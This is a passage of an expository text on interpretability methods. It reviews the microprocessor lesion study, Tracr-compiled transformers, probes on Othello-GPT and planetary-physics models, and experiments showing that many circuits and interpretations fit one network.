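In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

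| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Groups that store state, invert signals or control registers | How the chip computes; physically, it has only one type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
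| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | The five examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic | In Pitfall, no effect of the accumulator on the registers, though there is one |
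| Summarise all activity in six components | Components that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes instructions |

In the removal experiment, the label "Donkey Kong transistor" correctly describes what happened when the transistor was missing, but it does not name a part of the machine's design. The transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds two bits, which that game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. The brightness result shows that a transistor can correlate strongly with something it has no direct part in producing.

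The chip also supports the prediction about diagrams, although Jonas and Kording did not set out to test it. The games' instructions are in memory outside the processor, so the same register could hold a character's position in one game and a score in another, and no one could tell which from a diagram of the processor.

An adder adds in every game, and a student of electrical engineering could find the adders in the diagram, but the methods did not. Differences between the games therefore don't explain why the methods did so badly. Part of the trouble was that the simulation was too slow to play the games, so it produced only a narrow range of behaviour. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains, though they see little reason to expect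 these methods to do better on brains.

### Programs compiled into networks

Most machines that people now want to interpret are neural networks. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) made test cases of this kind with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as letters or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Its layers read these numbers and add to them. Attention heads move information between positions, and small networks called MLPs transform the information at each position.

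One program compiled with Tracr calculates what fraction of the letters so far were "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns each operation in the program into an attention head or an MLP, and orders them so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It also reserves separate dimensions for each variable. The compiled model keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the letter is an "x", and one holds the fraction. An MLP calculates whether the letter is an "x", and an attention head averages the results over the letters so far to get the fraction.

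The compiler labels the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, but drops these labels when it writes out the weights in the last step. The weights contain only numbers, even though the variables are still there and the output depends on them. This matches the prediction about missing symbols. The prediction about diagrams also still applies, because the program specifies what the network does with the token "x", but whether "x" marks a wrong answer or a kiss depends on where the sequences come from.

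Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to reverse the process. They generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to recover each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the original exactly in 26% of cases. In 73%, the program it produced gave the same outputs as the original.

One of the inexact answers shows why the two figures differ. One version of a program took the absolute value of a number, while the other replaced the number with 0 if it was negative. These operations give different results for −3, but the number was a count and could not be negative. The two programs are therefore equivalent under a constraint that appears in neither program, much like the pairs of mechanisms in Horswill's analysis of Polly.

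Such coincidences are common. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had duplicate text. Thurnherr and Riesen add that two different programs may compile to identical weights, in which case no one could tell from the network which one the programmer wrote. Their success is limited to programs of 5 to 12 lines, and the decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled.

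Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, whereas training produces dense, unstructured weights. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 transformers with more realistic weights to follow known circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task.

Their training method uses interchange interventions. They run the network on one input but replace the activity of one part with the activity it would have on another input. If that part corresponds to a variable in the intended program, the network's output should change as the program's output would if the variable's value were replaced in the same way.

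An earlier version of the method altered only the parts that were supposed to matter, so it could miss effects from other parts. Suppose one part calculates 3x + 2 as intended, while two spare parts add x and −x to the output. The spare parts cancel, so the network passes every test of the intended part, but replacing the activity of one spare part changes the answer. A reading taken from the specification would be wrong because it assumes that nothing outside the circuit affects the output. Gupta and colleagues found such effects in networks trained the earlier way, and removed them by also penalising the network whenever changing a spare part altered its output.

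They then tested five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see whether they matter, did best, together with a refined version of edge attribution patching. The basic version did poorly. It estimates effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and the gradients in these models were very small, so the ranking may be different for other networks. The known circuits may not be entirely accurate, because setting parts outside them to zero did affect the output, though many researchers regard zeroing as an unreliable test.

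### What a probe measures

For an ordinary trained network, people choose an architecture and an objective, such as predicting the next word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights instead of a person writing the program. The specification doesn't describe the internal states, so researchers have to discover what those states convey.

A common tool is the probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal states. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record its state and the true value of the property each time, train the classifier on some of these pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest. The accuracy is only an estimate of correlational content, because Rosenschein's definition covers every possible history and the probe is tested on a sample.

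A probe with a perfect score in one environment may therefore make errors in another. A probe trained on the ring robot's register in a four-cell ring would always identify the right cell there. In a five-cell ring it would be right at only three cells, because it would output cell 0 at cell 4 and cell 1 at cell 0.

A poor score can also mislead. Suppose the property is "the robot is at cell 1 or cell 2" on the four-cell ring, where the register holds 01 or 10 at those cells and 00 or 11 at the others. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold separates these two pairs, so the best linear probe is wrong at one of the four cells. The register still carries the information, and a single XOR gate can extract it.

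Decoding a property also does not show that the network uses it, just as the indicator light on the ring robot's register had no effect on the parcels. The property may only vary with something the network uses, as brightness did with some of the chip's transistors. A powerful probe may also itself compute the property from other information in the state. As with the register, the way to test whether the network uses the property is to intervene on the state.

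### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiment of this kind began with a transformer called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board, in which a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the network on lists of moves to predict legal next moves rather than good ones, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

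The moves determine the board, so by Rosenschein's definition any state that records every move carries full information about the colour of every disc, whatever the network does with the record. It is therefore less surprising than it sounds that the network contains information about the board. It is more useful to ask what form that information is available in and whether the network's predictions depend on it.

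Li and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could recover the board from the network's activity much more accurately than a linear one. They then adjusted the activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for a chosen disc, and let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, which makes it hard to explain the result as memory of similar games.

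Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe was enough if they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. They could also change the network's predictions by adding vectors to its activity.

The difficulty with black and white resembles the one with cells 1 and 2. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. A linear probe cannot correctly combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, even if both are easy to read separately. "Black" described the board well but did not match the form of the information in the network. "Mine" and "yours" are closer to Agre's deictic terms, since they describe a disc by its relation to whoever is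 acting.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and finding similar board features across the models. This agreement makes it unlikely that the board features are a quirk of one network, but it is evidence only that the features correlate with the board, not that the models use them.

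This evidence counts against Brooks's remark that representations exist only in the observer. Observers chose the words "mine" and "yours", but they did not build a board into the network, and its predicted moves follow the altered board whether or not anyone describes the activity in those words. The changes made to the Sokoban agent's routes provide similar evidence from a system that acts.

### Good orbits, poor physics

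A network's success at a task can suggest an internal mechanism that it does not have. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planets' positions, and it predicted their future paths accurately. An observer might conclude that it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's path follows from the gravitational force acting on it.

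To test this, they trained the network further on new tasks and examined how it extrapolated. If it had organised what it learned around the quantities in Newton's theory, it should have used them in the new tasks, but it showed little tendency to do so. When they trained it to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed with the part of the data they used. They concluded that the network had learned separate heuristics instead of one compact model.

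This does not mean that the network had no information about forces. If x(t) is a planet's position at time t, its acceleration is approximately

(x(t + 1) − 2x(t) + x(t − 1)) / Δt²,

where Δt is the time between steps. A state that records three successive positions precisely enough therefore carries the acceleration, and multiplying this by the planet's mass gives the force. The result counts against something more specific, which is that the network uses one law of force wherever it makes predictions. Further training also alters a network, so it is not a perfectly clean test of what was there before. But a network organised around Newton's law would hardly have produced a different law for each part of the data.

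*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) illustrates the difference with the history of astronomy. Kepler fitted geometrical curves to the planets' orbits, while Newton gave the laws of motion that explain them. Even a transformer the size of GPT-2, trained on 20 billion tokens, did not develop internal representations of gravitational forces, so data up to that amount is evidently not enough. The paper looks for the cause in inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that an architecture and its training favour.

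### Many circuits for one network

Researchers use probes to test for a property they have named in advance. Mechanistic interpretability researchers are more ambitious and try to recover the whole algorithm that a network carries out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria identify a single such algorithm.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

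They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could serve as each algorithm's variables. They found 159 matches that held perfectly under interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a simplified neuron adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If an observer sets the threshold at 0.5, the neuron looks like an OR gate, because its activity exceeds the threshold when at least one input is on. If the observer sets it at 1.5, the neuron looks like an AND gate, because both inputs must be on. Both readings are correct as claims about information, because the activity equals the number of inputs that are on. They conflict only if someone insists that the neuron implements exactly one gate.

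When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that met the criterion.

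Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why. They also mention the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps to predict or control the network. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron.

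The result undermines the claim that a circuit must be the network's algorithm if it reproduces the network's outputs. It is less damaging to narrower claims about use. The same network can contain two circuits that are each sufficient for XOR, because it has more parts than it needs, and also have one group of neurons that responds to interventions like an OR gate and another that responds like an AND gate.

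### The rest of the network as an environment

Removing everything outside a circuit also changes the conditions in which the circuit works, because the rest of the network is part of the circuit's environment. Kaelbling and Rosenschein had argued more generally that the information in one part of a machine depends on constraints on the rest.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and measure how closely its outputs match those of the whole network. The replacements can be zeros, averages, or signals recorded on another input. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. For all tasks but one, they checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also gave the same answers as the intact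 network more often on new inputs.

On four language-model tasks, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on which of four automatic methods had found the circuits. These figures are for replacing signals with ones taken from other inputs, the mildest kind of replacement.

Feeding in zeros could be much worse than feeding in signals from other inputs. One task is to complete a range of years with an ending later than the first year, and it is the only task where Geng and colleagues counted correct endings instead of agreement with the intact network. They made circuits for it by editing a published one, then compared them in pairs. The score favoured the worse circuit in 4% of pairs with signals from other inputs, but in 53% with zeros. In those 53%, the favoured circuit was correct about 26 percentage points less often than the other circuit. Both tests used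 the same circuits, so the difference came from what the researchers fed into them.

Geng and colleagues then selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the signals that the circuits would normally have received. In 96 cases, the better circuit then got the better score. This is strong evidence that the altered surroundings contributed to those errors, but because the cases were hand-picked, we cannot infer how often this happens in general. Their standard for the better circuit is also imperfect, because they also replaced the outside signals when they tested the circuits' answers. A circuit that does well by this standard reproduces the network's answers, but may not be the mechanism that normally produces them.

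The same experiments provide some of the best recent evidence that particular internal connections matter. One published circuit completes sentences about one person giving something to another, and its task is to name the recipient. When the signals on every connection outside this circuit were replaced with signals from other inputs, it still gave the same answer as the intact language model 99% of the time. As Geng and colleagues swapped more of a circuit's connections for others, keeping its size the same, performance generally fell. The researchers who found the circuit chose to describe its task in terms of grammar, but that choice does not affect which swaps change the answer.
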